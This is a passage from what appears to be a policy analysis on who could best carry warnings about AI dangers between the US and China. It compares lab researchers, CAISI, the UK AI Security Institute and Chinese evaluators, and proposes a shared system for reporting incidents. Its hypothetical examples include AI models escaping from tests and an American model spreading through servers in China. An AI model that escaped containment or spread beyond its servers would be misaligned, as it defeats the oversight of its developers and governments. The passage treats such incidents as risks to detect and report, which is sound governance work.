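|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | First to see new abilities, but mainly in their own models | Tests several companies' models, with their consent | Know their own models well, but often treat safety as compliance | Strong in Shanghai, but may not see other labs' unreleased models |
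| Access at home | Good for executives, poor for most staff | Regular, but through a department with other priorities | A few founders meet top leaders | Through advisers such as Xue Lan |
| Credibility at home | Low on slowing down, higher on specific dangers | Hurt by the fight over its director | Hard to judge from outside | Apparently growing |
| Credibility abroad | Suspected of protecting an American lead | Suspected as part of the department that controls exports | Suspected of copying American models | Some, since Shanghai's results resembled Anthropic's |
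| Power to make a costly disclosure | High for their own accidents, low for models under export controls | Low if officials control what it publishes | High for model weights, unclear for accidents | Low without the consent of labs and officials |
| Continuity | People change companies but stay in the field | Poor in 2026 | Depends on which companies survive | Fairly good, with several of the same people since 2023 |

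American lab researchers are the best messengers about the danger of a particular model, because they know the most about it and have something to lose by reporting accidents. Government evaluators are better placed to bring comparable findings to two governments year after year. For CAISI, the US evaluator, that advantage is mostly theoretical today, because it cannot require access to models and may not be able to publish what it finds. Neither group has much evidence about whether the rival government would hold back. Intelligence agencies and diplomats at least study that question full time, so scientists would be wise to leave it to them and report only what they have seen themselves.

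### Dividing the work

Lab researchers and government evaluators can share the role of messenger. Suppose a model at a Chinese lab escapes from a test. The lab tells the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which reproduces the escape on computers with no outside connection and sends CAISI a description in an agreed format. CAISI asks American labs to run the same test, and two of their models escape as well. CAISI can then tell the White House that the problem is real and affects both countries' models. Both governments might then require labs to disconnect such tests from the internet, which would be a small restraint achieved without sending any model across a border.

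This plan would need a common vocabulary for incidents. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai discussed a shared way to classify incidents, report them and decide which are urgent. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies, still adversaries, agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggested starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

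Dividing the work adds handovers, and the message can stall at each one. Evaluators also have to remain able to contradict the labs. If CAISI merely repeated what American companies told it, a Chinese official might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

A third country could supply some of the missing independence. The UK AI Security Institute has access to leading American models, a record of publishing embarrassing results and a chief technology officer who also advises the Prime Minister. Beijing would not regard a close American ally as neutral, but it might find British test results easier to discuss than CAISI's, because the UK institute does not answer to the department that restricts chip exports to China.

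### What would change the ranking

Congress could make CAISI a much better messenger than the labs by giving it a legal right to test models before release and publish the results. If the National Security Agency did the testing instead, officials in Washington would take the findings more seriously, but Chinese scientists could hardly exchange methods with an American spy agency.

Lab researchers would be more effective messengers if the court dismissed the antitrust suit or regulators made clear which safety talks were lawful. American companies could then agree on common rules for reporting accidents and invite Chinese labs to adopt them. If the government put more of the companies' models under export controls, their researchers could show Chinese counterparts even less.

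The best messenger also depends on how much time there is. Two evaluators who meet every few months for years are the right people to work through a disagreement about how to measure a model's skill at biology. In an emergency, such as an American model spreading through servers in China, the engineers who built it would know best how to stop it, and they could call a Chinese colleague they already knew long before the two governments had agreed on a point of contact. The call would help only if their employer and the export authorities had already decided what the engineers were allowed to say.
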